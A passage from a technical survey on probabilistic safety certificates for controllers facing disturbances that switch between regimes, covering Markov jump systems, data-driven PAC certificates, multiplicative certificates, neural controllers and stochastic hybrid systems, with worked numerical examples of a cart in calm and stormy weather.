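The evidence for neural controllers is less direct. Giacobbe and colleagues took 16 controller–certificate pairs trained by Badings and colleagues and added disturbances such as random torques on a pendulum and slips on uneven terrain. Their most sensitive statistical monitor, which raises a false alarm in at most 5% of runs, detected a rising expected score in 43.1% of runs. But they had slowed the dynamics to get longer runs, and nobody had verified the certificates for the slowed dynamics, even without the added disturbances. The result shows that such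 violations can be detected, but not how often a new disturbance would invalidate a previously valid neural certificate.

### Safe regimes in an unsafe sequence

Certifying the controller separately in every regime covers runs that stay in one regime, but not runs that switch between regimes, which can be riskier than a run in any single regime.

The closed loop is still x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + w_k, and the cart faces one of two Gaussian regimes. In regime A, a steady side wind gives w_k a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The wind and the controller balance at x = 1.6, and the cart stays so close to that point that its risk is negligible. In regime B, w_k has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the cart wanders around x = 0 with a risk of about 0.05% per step.

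Suppose the regime switches from A to B when the cart is at 1.6. The controller brings the cart to 0.8, where a gust of 1.2 is enough to push it over the edge. Regime B produces such a gust with a probability of about 0.8%, sixteen times the usual risk per step. The risk falls to 0.2% at the next step and 0.09% at the one after, and soon returns to its usual level. Altogether, the switch adds about one percentage point to the total risk, as much as 18 ordinary steps in regime B. Ten steps of A, which is harmless on its own, followed by ten of B therefore carry a risk of about 1.5%, compared with about 1.0% for twenty steps of B from the middle of the track.

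The order of the regimes matters too. A switch from B to A adds almost nothing, because the side wind moves the cart gradually to 1.6 with little noise on the way.

A natural certificate for regime A is the danger score (x − 1.6)², which is zero at the balance point and 0.16 at the nearest edge. For regime B it is x², which reaches 4 at the edge. The cart is at regime A's balance point when the switch happens, so its score jumps from 0 to 2.56, or 64% of the unsafe level, although it has not moved. The supermartingale argument does not cover this jump, so a sound proof needs an extra condition on the states where a switch can happen. Certificates that depend on the regime include such a condition.

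Control theorists know a more drastic version of the problem, in which there is no noise at all. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, survey systems that switch between linear rules, and point out that switching between stable systems can make the whole unstable. Two rules for a pair of numbers are enough for an example:

- rule 1 sends (x, y) to (2y, 0);
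- rule 2 sends (x, y) to (0, 2x).

Either rule alone sends every state to (0, 0) within two steps. But if the system starts at (1, 0) and alternates between the rules, beginning with rule 2, the state goes to (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), and its distance from (0, 0) quadruples every two steps.

A switched linear system is exponentially stable under arbitrary switching exactly when its joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth per step that any sequence of switches can produce, is below 1. In the example the joint spectral radius is 2, although each rule alone has a spectral radius of 0. Shorten and colleagues also review results showing that deciding the stability of such systems is computationally intractable in general, and undecidable in some forms.

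The usual remedy is to require slow switching. In the example, a dwell time of two steps is enough because the state reaches zero before the rule changes. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (2024) studies a looser requirement that limits the average frequency of switches but allows a few in quick succession.

The cart cannot diverge in this way, because the controller halves its position in both regimes and only the noise differs. On a real road, a patch of ice also changes how the car responds to steering, which changes the rule f, so divergence is a real danger. Slow switching does not remove the cart's problem, because the cart is near 1.6 when regime A ends, however long that regime lasts, and the first gust of regime B hits it there. A minimum dwell time limits the number of such switches in a run but does not make any single switch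 safer, so a stability result from this literature cannot replace a safety bound.

### Average risk and the risk in a storm

Suppose a designer accounts for every regime and knows the correct long-run share of each. Let the risk of failure per step be 0.0001 in calm weather and 0.02 in a storm, with storms 5% of the time. The average risk per step is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001095. The risk over a 100-step mission depends on how the storm steps are spread across missions.

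If the regime is drawn independently at every step, the mission fails with probability 1 − (1 − 0.001095)¹⁰⁰ = 10.4%. If it is drawn once and kept for the whole mission, calm missions fail with probability 1.0% and stormy ones with probability 87%, which averages to 5.3%. An intermediate case is a Markov chain in which, at each step, a storm continues with probability 0.9 and calm weather turns stormy with probability 0.00526. Storms then last ten steps on average and still make up 5% of all steps in the long run.

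| How the regime changes | All missions | Start in calm | Start in storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New draw at every step | 10.4% | 10.3% | 12.1% |
| Markov chain, storms of ten steps on average | 9.2% | 8.5% | 23.4% |
| Fixed for the mission | 5.3% | 1.0% | 87% |

The average mission contains five storm steps in every row. Persistence lowers the average risk here because it concentrates those steps in fewer missions, and a mission can fail only once. A mission with a hundred storm steps would have two failures on average if it could continue after each one, but it counts as at most one loss.

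A limit of 10.4% holds for the average mission in every row of the table but, like the cart's pooled 10% bound in the previous section, does not cover a launch in a storm. Missions of a few seconds are close to the last row if regimes last for hours, as they did in the wind-farm records. If an operator launches a fleet of 100 drones together and the weather is fixed for the mission, the expected loss is one drone on a calm day and 87 on a stormy one. An insurer who treated the losses as independent would expect to lose about five every day.

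Persistence can also raise the average risk, even when the overall share of storm steps stays the same. Suppose the controller can withstand one storm step but fails if two come in a row. With independent draws, the probability that two given consecutive steps are both stormy is 0.05² = 0.25%. With the Markov chain it is 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%, 18 times as high. The increase over a whole mission is smaller because the stormy pairs cluster. The chance of at least one such pair in 100 steps rises from 21% to 40%.

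An i.i.d. calculation with the correct averages is not always conservative. It overstates the average risk when each storm step does its damage separately, but it can understate that risk when damage builds up over consecutive steps. The position and speed of most physical systems depend partly on past gusts, so understatement is hard to rule out without a model of storm persistence.

### Certificates built from recorded disturbances

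In practice designers seldom know μ and have to build the certificate from a log of past disturbances.

Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*, replaced the expected next score with an average over sampled noise and added a safety margin. They set the number of samples with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its mean. Wu and colleagues question that step in later papers in the same line of work. The inequality applies to a function fixed in advance, but the method chooses its certificate after seeing the data, so the certificate may fit that sample better than the next one.

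The method of Wu and colleagues deals with this problem through PAC bounds. The abbreviation stands for "probably approximately correct" and refers to guarantees that hold with high confidence up to a small error. They assume that the rule f is known, that the disturbances are bounded, and that M recorded disturbances are i.i.d. draws from the unknown law. Their main certificate is a function h whose sign runs opposite to the danger score, so that high values are good. It must satisfy two conditions:

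- h(x) ≤ 0 at every unsafe state that the system can reach in one step;
- h(f(x, d)) ≥ γh(x) for every safe state x and every recorded disturbance d, with a fixed γ between 0 and 1.

Let S be the set of safe states where h is positive. If the second condition holds for the next disturbance, a system in S stays in S. The recorded disturbances satisfy this condition by construction, but we don't know how many future disturbances will violate it.

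The answer comes from the scenario approach, a technique for optimisation under sampled constraints. The function h is a polynomial with m adjustable coefficients. An optimisation program chooses them to make h large on average, subject to the two conditions. Because the coefficients enter linearly, at most m of the recorded disturbances determine the solution, and all the others act as tests that it has passed. If more than a fraction ε of all possible disturbances violated the condition, passing so many tests would be unlikely. The precise requirement is

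M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m).

With confidence at least 1 − δ, the system then stays in S for one step with probability at least 1 − ε from every state in S. After each successful step it is again in S and faces a fresh disturbance, so it remains in S for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ.

A polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has 15 coefficients and requires 4,382 samples for ε = 1% and 99.9% confidence. The same paper gives another bound that can also handle certificates that are not linear in their coefficients. It uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. For the same polynomial, this bound requires about 66,000 samples, and its guarantee covers only one step.

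For a two-dimensional polynomial system, the first example, a worst-case certificate that holds for every possible disturbance covers 45% of the safe set. The sampled certificate covers 65% at ε = 1% and guarantees five safe steps with probability 95%. For a predator–prey model, the worst-case method finds no certificate, while the sampled one covers 73% of the safe set at ε = 10%. Neither method finds a certificate for a jet-engine model, even at ε = 99%. For that model, Wu and colleagues used a version that bounds the average score and guarantees a single step. It gave a growth constant of 0.0479, compared with 0.0379 when the disturbance distribution was known. The difference of 0.01 is the margin they had added for sampling error.

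Each of the ten examples in these experiments uses one fixed disturbance distribution for both the samples and the system. The experiments therefore test how much is lost by not knowing the distribution, but not what happens when it changes.

Regime switching undermines all three uses of the i.i.d. assumption in the argument. The samples must be independent of each other, or M samples do not count as M separate tests. The next disturbance must come from the same distribution as the samples, or the tests do not apply to it. Each disturbance in operation must also be independent of the past, or the factors 1 − ε cannot be multiplied together.

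Under the Markov chain from the table, a 100-step log that starts in calm weather has a 0.99474¹⁰⁰, or 59%, chance of containing no storm. In most cases, the designer would therefore certify the controller against calm weather alone, with no sign in the data that anything is missing. The confidence level 1 − δ does not cover this error because it accounts only for random sampling error under a single distribution.

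A longer log helps if it is long compared with the regimes. If the cart's noise is bounded and the polynomial has five coefficients, a 95% guarantee over twenty steps needs ε = 0.256%. At 99.9% confidence, the formula then requires about 9,300 samples, which take about a quarter of an hour to collect at ten steps per second. If the weather switched as slowly as in Pinson and Madsen's fit for the Nysted wind farm, a log of that length that began in the smooth regime would miss the rough one with probability 96%, even though the rough regime prevails about a third of the time. The log's value depends on how many separate rough periods it covers, and sampling faster does not increase that number.

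A designer could instead collect single disturbances from many randomly chosen days. These samples would be nearly independent and would include each regime in proportion to how often it occurs. But they would describe the distribution pooled across regimes, which gives no bound for a mission in a storm. Multiplying 1 − ε over consecutive steps would also still require independence between steps.

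A controller's own actions can also make old data unrepresentative. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) examines this problem in power grids, where operators check that losing any one component will not overload the rest. A certificate calibrated on historical cases is valid if old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. But the controller changes the grid's operating point, so new cases differ from old ones. Reweighting the old cases would require knowing how much more or less likely each has become, which is unknown. The paper therefore calibrates on a fresh sample from current operation. If the disturbance switches regimes, a fresh sample describes only the regime in which it was collected, so it can support a safety certificate only until the next switch.

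## Markov jump models and certificates that depend on the regime

The certificates in the previous section failed because they left the regime out of the model. A Markov jump system puts it in. In such a system the regime follows a Markov chain with transition probabilities p_ij, as in the earlier weather models, and each of the M regimes has its own rule of motion and disturbance law. When r_k = i,

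x_{k+1} = f_i(x_k, π(x_k), w_k), with w_k drawn from μ_i.

For the cart, only the distribution of w_k differs between calm and storm. Becker and Hermanns (2026), in *Stability Checking of Markov Jump Linear Systems via Probabilistic Temporal Logic*, list flight control, power systems and robotic exoskeletons among the applications of Markov jump linear systems. In the systems they study, each regime has linear dynamics and the switching is the only source of randomness.

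### The joint state

A process is Markov if, given its present state, its past does not help predict its future. The cart's position alone is not Markov. Suppose the cart is at x = 0. If the last five pushes were all tiny, the weather is probably calm and the next push will probably be tiny too. If some of them had a size near 1, there is a storm, and the next push could throw the cart off the track. Two carts at the same position can therefore face very different risks, but any function of position alone gives them the same value.

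The pair (x_k, r_k), called the joint state, restores the Markov property. If the cart is at x in regime i, the next disturbance has law μ_i and the next regime is j with probability p_ij, regardless of earlier history. In the linear case of Becker and Hermanns, the system moves from (x, i) to (A_i x, j) with probability p_ij, where A_i is the matrix of regime i.

Adding the regime to the state requires much less computation than adding another physical quantity, because the regime takes only M values. It also gives a separate risk for each starting regime, which an operator about to launch in a storm needs.

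### The exact recursion

Let F_n(x, i) be the probability of entering the unsafe set within n steps from joint state (x, i). It equals 1 if x is unsafe. For safe x, F_0(x, i) = 0 and

F_n(x, i) = Σ_j p_ij E_i[F_{n−1}(x′, j)],

where x′ = f_i(x, π(x), w) is the next position and E_i averages over w with law μ_i. This is the recursion from the first section with a sum over the next regime added.

The computation required depends on how one stores F_n. *Multiplicative Barrier Certificates for Probabilistic Safety of Markov Jump Systems* (Samari, Della Rossa and colleagues, 2024) considers systems in which the regime is the only randomness. If the rules are linear and flat surfaces bound the safe set, F_n is constant on each of a finite number of regions. That number can grow exponentially with the horizon, because each sequence of regimes moves the state differently and so has its own set of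 starting points that lead to failure. Two regimes and twenty steps give 2²⁰ sequences, about a million, and each can divide the state space in a new place.

When every regime has noise, F_n has no such exact description and is usually approximated on a grid. The computation grows linearly with the horizon but exponentially with the dimension of the state. The cart needs only 16,000 updates, for 400 cells, two regimes and twenty steps. A drone with six state variables and 400 cells along each axis would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ cells per regime.

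The problem is even harder without a time horizon. Becker and Hermanns point out that, even for a single linear rule with no randomness, deciding whether the state ever reaches certain simple sets is at least as hard as the Skolem problem, a question about number sequences that has been open for decades.

### One certificate per regime

A certificate again replaces the equation with an inequality. It now consists of M functions V_1, …, V_M, one for each regime, such that

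- V_i(x) ≥ 0 for every state x and regime i;
- V_i(x) ≥ C for every unsafe x and every i;
- Σ_j p_ij E_i[V_j(x′)] ≤ V_i(x) + c for every safe x and every i.

The probability of failure within N steps from (x_0, i) is then at most (V_i(x_0) + Nc)/C.

The proof is the one in the first section, with V_{r_k}(x_k) in place of B(x_k). Because the joint state is Markov, the expected next score given the whole past equals the left side of the third condition, so line (★) also holds for the switching process. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, give another proof for systems without regimes, and it carries over to the joint state. They show by backward induction from the last step that the certificate plus the remaining allowance is at least the exact failure probability at every stage. A certificate thus gives an upper bound on F_n without requiring F_n to be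 computed.

The third condition also covers the jump in score from 0 to 2.56 in the side-wind example. If the wind drops with probability 0.01 per step, the averaged condition counts the jump as only 0.01 × 2.56 = 0.0256 at each step before the switch, so a large jump can satisfy the condition if it is rare enough.

Lavaei and Frazzoli (2022), in *Compositional Controller Synthesis for Interconnected Stochastic Systems with Markovian Switching*, use a stronger condition in which the right side is κV_i(x) + c for some κ below 1. When c ≤ (1 − κ)C, it gives the bound

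1 − (1 − V_i(x_0)/C)(1 − c/C)^N.

For the cart in calm weather, this bound is 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or 4.88%, slightly below the 5% from the simpler formula. The cart's risk under the rare gusts of ±2 from the first section equals this bound exactly, so no bound based only on the mean and variance can be lower.

For a system with many parts, a certificate can be built from certificates for the parts. One example is a network of 200 rooms in which each room's dynamics switch at random. If every room had just two regimes, the network would have 2²⁰⁰ combined regimes, too many to list. The method instead finds a certificate for each room separately. A single room's certificate proves nothing on its own, but a suitably weighted sum of all of them satisfies the condition for the whole network if a matrix inequality on how the rooms influence each other holds.

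### The cart in a storm that may come and go

This example uses the severe storm, with a standard deviation of 1, and the same Markov chain for the weather as the 100-step missions. A storm continues at the next step with probability 0.9, and 5% of steps are stormy in the long run, so a calm step is followed by a stormy one with probability 0.05 × 0.1/0.95 = 1/190.

Let s_i(n) be the expected sum of the squared disturbances over the next n steps, starting in regime i. The functions x² + s_i(n), with one pair for each number n of steps remaining, form a certificate with no growth constant. After one step the expected score is 0.25x² + s_i(n), because s_i(n) already includes the next disturbance and all later ones. This is at most the current score, x² + s_i(n). At the end s_i(0) = 0 and an unsafe cart has a score of at least 4, so the bound for a cart that starts at x = 0 is s_i(20)/4.

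It remains to count storm steps. The influence of the starting regime shrinks by the factor 1 − 0.1 − 1/190 = 0.8947 per step. Step k is therefore stormy with probability

- 0.05(1 − 0.8947^k) after a calm start;
- 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8947^k after a stormy start.

Summed over the steps k = 0 to 19, this gives 0.576 expected storm steps after a calm start and 9.05 after a stormy one. A start from the long-run mix gives 20 × 0.05 = 1. Each storm step contributes 1 to the sum of squares and each calm step 0.01:

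- calm start: (0.576 × 1 + 19.424 × 0.01)/4 = 0.193;
- long-run mix: (1 × 1 + 19 × 0.01)/4 = 0.298;
- stormy start: (9.05 × 1 + 10.95 × 0.01)/4 = 2.29.

So the certificate bounds the risk by 19% if the run starts in calm weather and by 30% if we know only the long-run share of time spent in each regime. If the run starts in a storm, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. A single function x² for both regimes would give an uninformative bound for either start, because we would have to allow for a storm at every step, which gives 20 × 1/4 = 5.

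The 19% bound requires a certificate that changes with the time remaining. With two fixed functions x² + h_i and one constant c, the best choice is h_calm = 0, h_storm = 9.405 and c = 0.0595. This c is the long-run average of the squared disturbance, so the bound for twenty steps from a calm start is 20 × 0.0595/4, or 30%. The certificate does not use the fact that a run starting in calm weather has fewer storm steps than average.

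A different pair of fixed functions gives a tighter bound than both. The score is still x² in calm weather, but every position in a storm scores 4, as if the cart had already failed. In calm weather the expected score then rises by at most (189/190) × 0.01 + (1/190) × 4 = 0.031, so the bound is 20 × 0.031/4 = 15.5%. The bound holds however violent the storm is and however long it lasts. It depends on storms only through the probability that one begins, and if they began twice as often, it would be 26%.

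The table compares the bounds with the actual risk under two noise distributions with these variances. In the last row, the disturbance is zero except for gusts of ±2, which occur with probability 0.25% in each calm step and 25% in each storm step.

| | Start in calm | Long-run mix | Start in storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound, x² + h_i with one constant | 29.8% | 41.5% | none |
| Bound, x² + s_i(n) | 19.3% | 29.8% | none |
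| Bound, every storm scored as a failure | 15.5% | 20.5% | none |
| Actual risk, Gaussian noise | about 3% | about 5% | about 40% |
| Actual risk, gusts of ±2 | 11% | 15% | 79% |

The Gaussian row shows that the certificates are loose by a factor of about five or more after a calm start. The gust row shows that most of this gap comes from using only means and variances, and that no choice of V_i based on them could give a bound below 11%. The missing bound for a start in a storm matters little, because the best possible one would be at least 79%.

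Storm persistence doesn't change the 29.8% in the second row, because the expected number of storm steps when starting from the long-run mix is 1 whether storms last one step or a hundred. Its only effect is to lower the risk from a calm start and raise it from a stormy one.

### Growth on average and growth on a typical path

When a state is multiplied by a random factor at each step, its expected value can grow even though a typical path shrinks. Suppose the state either doubles or shrinks to a quarter at each step, with equal probability. Its expected value is multiplied by (2 + 1/4)/2 = 1.125 per step. But a typical path doubles about as often as it shrinks, and one doubling and one shrinking together multiply the state by 1/2, so the typical factor per step is √(1/2), or about 0.71.

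After twenty steps the mean is 10.5 times the starting value, while the median is about a thousandth of it. The mean is so much larger because some rare paths grow very large. The path that doubles every time has a probability of one in 2²⁰ and ends at 2²⁰ times the starting value, so it alone contributes 1 to the mean of 10.5.

Control theorists define stability separately for each kind of growth. A system is mean-square stable if the expected square of the state tends to zero, and almost surely stable if the state tends to zero with probability 1. The doubling and quartering system is almost surely stable but not mean-square stable.

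Mean-square stability is easy to test for linear rules. The standard method, described by Becker and Hermanns, tracks each regime's contribution to the expected square of the state and checks whether a matrix that advances these contributions by one step has spectral radius below 1. Almost-sure stability has no comparably simple test. *Almost Sure Stability of Continuous-Time Markov Jump Linear Systems* (Bolzern, Colaneri and De Nicolao, 2005) uses simulation to estimate whether the logarithm of the state's size decreases on average over several consecutive switches. In its example, one coordinate grows at rate 2 for five sixths of the time and decays at rate 15 for the rest, so its average growth rate is 2 × 5/6 − 15/6 = −0.83. The system is almost surely stable but not mean-square stable. The test did not detect almost-sure stability over three switches, but over six it confirmed it in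 all 100 repetitions.

Bolzern and colleagues consider almost-sure stability the most useful notion in practice, because mean-square stability can be too strict. But almost-sure stability is too weak for a safety proof, because it concerns the limit, and a path can leave the safe set long before it converges. Suppose each of the two regimes now continues with probability 0.9, instead of being chosen afresh at every step. Each regime still fills half the time, so the typical factor stays at 0.71. But the chance that the state ever reaches 1,024 times its starting value rises from 0.8% to 44%.

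### Multiplicative certificates

Samari and colleagues try to turn almost-sure stability into a safety bound. They argue that certificates with the averaged condition, which they call summative, may not exist for a system that grows in mean but shrinks typically. Their multiplicative certificate consists of non-negative functions W_1, …, W_M with W_i(x) ≤ S at every starting state, W_i(x) > U at every unsafe state for some U > S, and

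Π_j W_j(f_j(x))^{p_ij} ≤ γW_i(x) for some γ < 1.

Here i is the regime of the step just taken and j the regime of the next one. The left side is a geometric mean, so rare large values affect it less than they would an ordinary mean. For the doubling and quartering system, W_1 = W_2 = |x| works, since √(2|x| × |x|/4) ≈ 0.71|x|.

The theorem has two further premises. There must be a closed subset of the starting states, which may be called the inner set, whose interior contains every point where some W_i is zero. And every regime must map the inner set into the set of starting states. If α is the largest value of 1/W_i outside the inner set, the theorem says that the system ever fails with probability at most

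log(αS)/log(αU).

There is no time limit. For γ above 1, the paper gives a finite-horizon version in which log γ serves as the growth constant.

The paper omits all its proofs for lack of space, and the theorem as printed is false. A counterexample is the doubling and quartering system, started anywhere with |x| ≤ 2, with unsafe set |x| ≥ 4 and inner set |x| ≤ 1. All the premises hold with S = 2, α = 1 and U arbitrarily close to 4, so the theorem limits the risk to log 2/log 4 = 50%, or slightly more. But from x = 2, the system fails on the first step with probability 1/2. Otherwise it drops to 0.5, from where three doublings in a row, which have probability 1/8, take it to 4. The risk is therefore at least 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/8 = 9/16, or 56%, within four steps, and it is 61.8% over unlimited time.

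Taking logarithms turns the product condition into a sum, so log(αW_i) satisfies the averaged condition. The argument probably breaks because the supermartingale bound also needs a nonnegative score, and log(αW_i) can be arbitrarily negative inside the inner set. The bound does not count the new chance to fail that a path gets when it enters the inner set and comes out again. If αW_i is at least 1 wherever the system can go, the bound is correct, and the multiplicative certificate is an ordinary additive one with V_i = log(αW_i).

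The counterexample also has an additive certificate, though not a polynomial one. With V = |x|^0.694, the expected next score equals the present score, and the bound from |x| = 2 is (2/4)^0.694 = 61.8%, which is the exact risk. This fits a general result cited by Bolzern and colleagues that, for a small enough power, stability of the expected power of the state coincides with almost-sure stability. *Almost sure Stability of Stochastic Switched Systems* (2022), one of the papers from which Samari and colleagues took the idea of the product condition, characterises almost-sure stability by several Lyapunov functions, energy-like functions that prove convergence. The product condition is sound for this purpose because convergence does not depend on which states the system visits along the way.

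Even where the bound is valid, it improves slowly. Certifying a risk of 5% with αS = 2 requires αU = 2²⁰, whereas an additive certificate requires only a ratio of 20 between the unsafe and starting scores.

#### How the search works

To find the functions, Samari and colleagues write each W_i as a weighted sum of chosen terms, such as x_1 and x_2, with unknown weights. They fix γ, S and U, then use a solver to find weights that satisfy the conditions at a finite set of sample states. They then run a counterexample loop like the one in the first section. The loop ends with a proof when the solver finds no violation anywhere in the space.

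The paper describes the first step as a problem in linear inequalities, but the product condition is not linear in the weights. With p_ij = 1/2, squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality. With probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, clearing the fractional exponents requires raising both sides to the tenth power, and with the cart's probability of 1/190, to the 190th. Persistent regimes may make this search much harder. Both case studies avoid the difficulty by drawing the regime afresh at each step with probability 1/2.

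#### The two case studies

The system in the first study has two non-negative coordinates. Regime 1 multiplies the first by 2.01 and sets the second to zero, and regime 2 does the same with the coordinates swapped. The system starts within distance 1 of the origin and is unsafe when both coordinates lie between 95 and 100. The search took about five seconds and found W_1 = x_1 + 4.45x_2 and W_2 = 4.45x_1 + x_2, from which the theorem gives a safety probability of 68%.

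Samari and colleagues' proof that no additive certificate exists here covers only homogeneous polynomials with c = 0. The function x_1^0.99 + x_2^0.99, which is not a polynomial, is an additive certificate with c = 0, because 2.01^0.99 is just under 2. It proves safety with probability at least 99.2%. The true probability is 100%, because one coordinate is zero after any step, so both can never be near 95.

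In the second study, weather switches the flow of air traffic between adverse and favourable conditions every 20 minutes. The state consists of the number of aircraft in a buffer and the backlog of delayed aircraft. Samari and colleagues replace the random number of arrivals with its mean, 4.9. With linear functions, the multiplicative certificate gives a safety probability of 97% over unlimited time, compared with 63% for the best additive one.

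That comparison does not support the product condition, because the system as modelled can never reach the unsafe set. The certificate is computed for a buffer and a backlog between 1 and 5, but from starting values of about 1.01 each, the matrices as printed take the state out of this range in one step in every regime. The unsafe set requires both values to lie between 4.95 and 5, but under the model's equations the buffer exceeds the backlog by exactly the number of arrivals, 4.9, after every step. Since failure is impossible in both studies, neither could have revealed the error in the theorem.

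### Neural controllers

For a neural controller the additive condition is the one to build on. In regime i the verifier has to prove that

E_i[Σ_j p_ij V_j(f_i(x, π(x), w))] ≤ V_i(x) + c

at every safe x. If the V_j are networks, the sum inside the brackets is a network too, made of the V_j side by side with their outputs weighted by p_ij. The methods of the first section then apply as they stand, with a separate list of cell probabilities for each μ_i. M regimes need M passes, and each pass evaluates up to M certificate networks. On the cart's track, cells of width 0.01 come to 400 per regime and 800 in total. Treating the noise level as another continuous coordinate with 400 cells of its own would take 160,000.

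General-purpose tools can do part of this. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a program that computes guaranteed bounds on neural network outputs, shows how to write a certificate's conditions so that the program can check them over a box of states. The tutorial takes the controller and certificate as given. It treats closed loops without noise, so for a Markov jump system one would first have to replace the expectation with a sum over cells.

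Training is harder to separate by regime than checking, because the condition for one regime can include the certificates of others. If the verifier finds a counterexample in calm weather, the fix may be to lower V_storm, which appears in the calm condition. Each regime that can switch into a storm must then be rechecked whenever V_storm changes.

The certificate can depend on the regime even if the controller does not. The cart's network takes only x as input, yet all the bounds in the table apply to it, because V_i is part of the proof and never runs on the cart. Only choosing between the table's columns requires knowing the weather at launch.

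A controller that observes the regime can react to it, for example by adding a constant −0.8 to its command to cancel the side wind of 0.8. This could hold the cart in the middle of the track, whereas a controller that doesn't observe the regime lets it drift to 1.6. Lavaei and Frazzoli assume that a device identifies the regime for the controller in real time, and they call this assumption standard in the literature. The proof then depends on the device. If it identifies the regime late or incorrectly, the model no longer describes the system.

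A better controller does not always lead to a better certificate. In the severe storm, the command −x is safer than −0.5x, but switching to −x during storms would leave the bound from a calm start at 19%. This is because, with x² as the score, the growth condition is tightest at x = 0, where both commands are zero.

Almost no work seems to certify neural controllers under Markov switching, even in 2025 and 2026. Kong and colleagues trained controllers and certificates together for four systems with a required probability of 95%, including a pendulum swing-up under random forces, but each system has a single noise model. *VeRecycle* (2025) starts from neural reach-avoid certificates for one stochastic system and examines how much of them still holds after the system changes, but it assigns no probabilities to when changes occur. On the controller side, the closest work is *Neural-NPV Control*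 (2026), in which Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues train a controller and a Lyapunov function that both take a measured parameter of the plant as an input. A controller could use an observed regime in the same way. They tested the method on a pendulum with one such parameter and a quadrotor with three. Their evaluation is empirical, not a proof, and the parameter does not follow a Markov chain.

Sampling whole runs avoids the need for a certificate. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) defines a scenario as a starting state plus a complete sequence of disturbances drawn from a random process, and seeks statistical guarantees over such scenarios for a finite horizon. The runs must be independent of each other, but the disturbances within a run may depend on each other in any way, so the definition covers a process that switches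 regimes. By elementary statistics, 135 independent runs without a failure show with 99.9% confidence that the risk per run is at most 5%. This bound applies only to the mix of starting regimes in the sample. An operator who wants the same bound for launches in a storm needs 135 safe runs that start in a storm, which is practically impossible for the cart because it fails in about 40% of such runs.

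## Stochastic hybrid systems: switching in continuous time

In a Markov jump system, the regime can change only at a time step, with probabilities that do not depend on where the vehicle is. But weather can change between steps, and a car can change the regime by driving onto ice. Stochastic hybrid systems cover both cases. They combine a state x that changes continuously, such as position and speed, with a regime that changes by jumps, and either can change randomly. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) lists traffic networks, power grids and biological systems among the applications.

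### Where chance enters

| Class | Motion between jumps | What jumps | What sets the moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise deterministic Markov process | no noise | regime, state or both | a random rate, or a boundary |
| Switching diffusion | Brownian noise | regime | random rates |
| Jump diffusion | Brownian noise | state | a Poisson process |

Some authors use the term "stochastic hybrid system" more loosely. *Probabilistic safety verification of stochastic hybrid systems using barrier certificates*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues, applies it to systems in which only the starting state is random.

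*p-Safe Analysis of Stochastic Hybrid Processes* (Wisniewski, Bujorianu and Sloth, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of jump in a piecewise deterministic process. A spontaneous jump occurs at a rate λ(x), so its probability in a short time h is about λ(x)h. The probability that none occurs before time t is exp(−∫λ(x_s)ds), with the integral taken along the path from 0 to t. A forced jump occurs when the state hits a boundary.

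Ice on a road can be modelled as either a forced switch or a random one. If a map shows where a patch begins, the switch is forced when the car reaches its edge. If the designer knows only that patches occur at random, once every 2 km on average, a car travelling at v metres per second meets them at a rate of v/2000 per second. The chance of meeting none on a trip of d metres is exp(−d/2000) whatever the speed, so driving slowly delays meeting ice but doesn't make it less likely on a given trip.

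The switching rate alone can decide whether a starting point is safe. Wisniewski and colleagues test their method on a system with two regimes in the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1:

- regime 0 moves the state with velocity (2x_1 − x_2² + 2, x_2);
- regime 1 moves it with velocity (x_1, x_2).

The unsafe set is the corner where x_1 + x_2 > 1.7, and a run ends when the state leaves the square. The switching rate is 0, 5 or 100. Solving the equations at rate 0 shows that a run starting at (0, 0.5) always fails in regime 0 and never fails in regime 1. At rate 100, a run from the same point moves at roughly the average of the two regimes' velocities, which takes it into the unsafe corner whichever regime it starts in.

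The same paper distinguishes strong p-safety, in which every starting state has a risk of at most p, from weak p-safety, which limits only the average risk over a distribution of starting states. The cart's pooled 10% bound was weak because it held on average but not for a launch in a storm.

### The generator of a switching diffusion

In a switching diffusion, regime i has its own average velocity f_i and its own noise matrix g_i:

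dx = f_i(x, π(x)) dt + g_i(x) dW,

where W is Brownian motion. The regime changes from i to j at rate λ_ij(x). As in discrete time, the certificate consists of one function V_i per regime. The generator, written 𝓛, gives the expected rate of change of the score:

(𝓛V)_i(x) = ∇V_i(x)·f_i(x, π(x)) + ½Tr(g_i(x)ᵀ∇²V_i(x)g_i(x)) + Σ_j λ_ij(x)V_j(x).

The first term is the drift term, the slope of the score times the velocity, and it is the only term that contains the controller. In the diffusion term, ∇²V_i is the matrix of second derivatives, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Where the score curves upwards, noise raises it on average, because Brownian noise has no preferred direction and a push uphill raises the score more than an equal push downhill lowers it.

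The last sum is the regime term. By convention λ_ii = −Σ_{j≠i} λ_ij, so the sum equals Σ_{j≠i} λ_ij(x)(V_j(x) − V_i(x)), which is the rate of each switch times the change in score it causes, summed over all possible switches.

Now suppose that no V_i is ever negative, that V_i(x) ≥ C at every unsafe x, and that (𝓛V)_i(x) ≤ c at every safe x in every regime. Follow the system until it fails or until time T, whichever comes first. By Dynkin's formula, the continuous-time version of adding up expected changes step by step, the expected final score is the starting score plus the expected integral of the generator along the path. That integral is at most cT, and the last step of the discrete-time proof then gives

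P(failure by time T) ≤ (V_i(x_0) + cT)/C.

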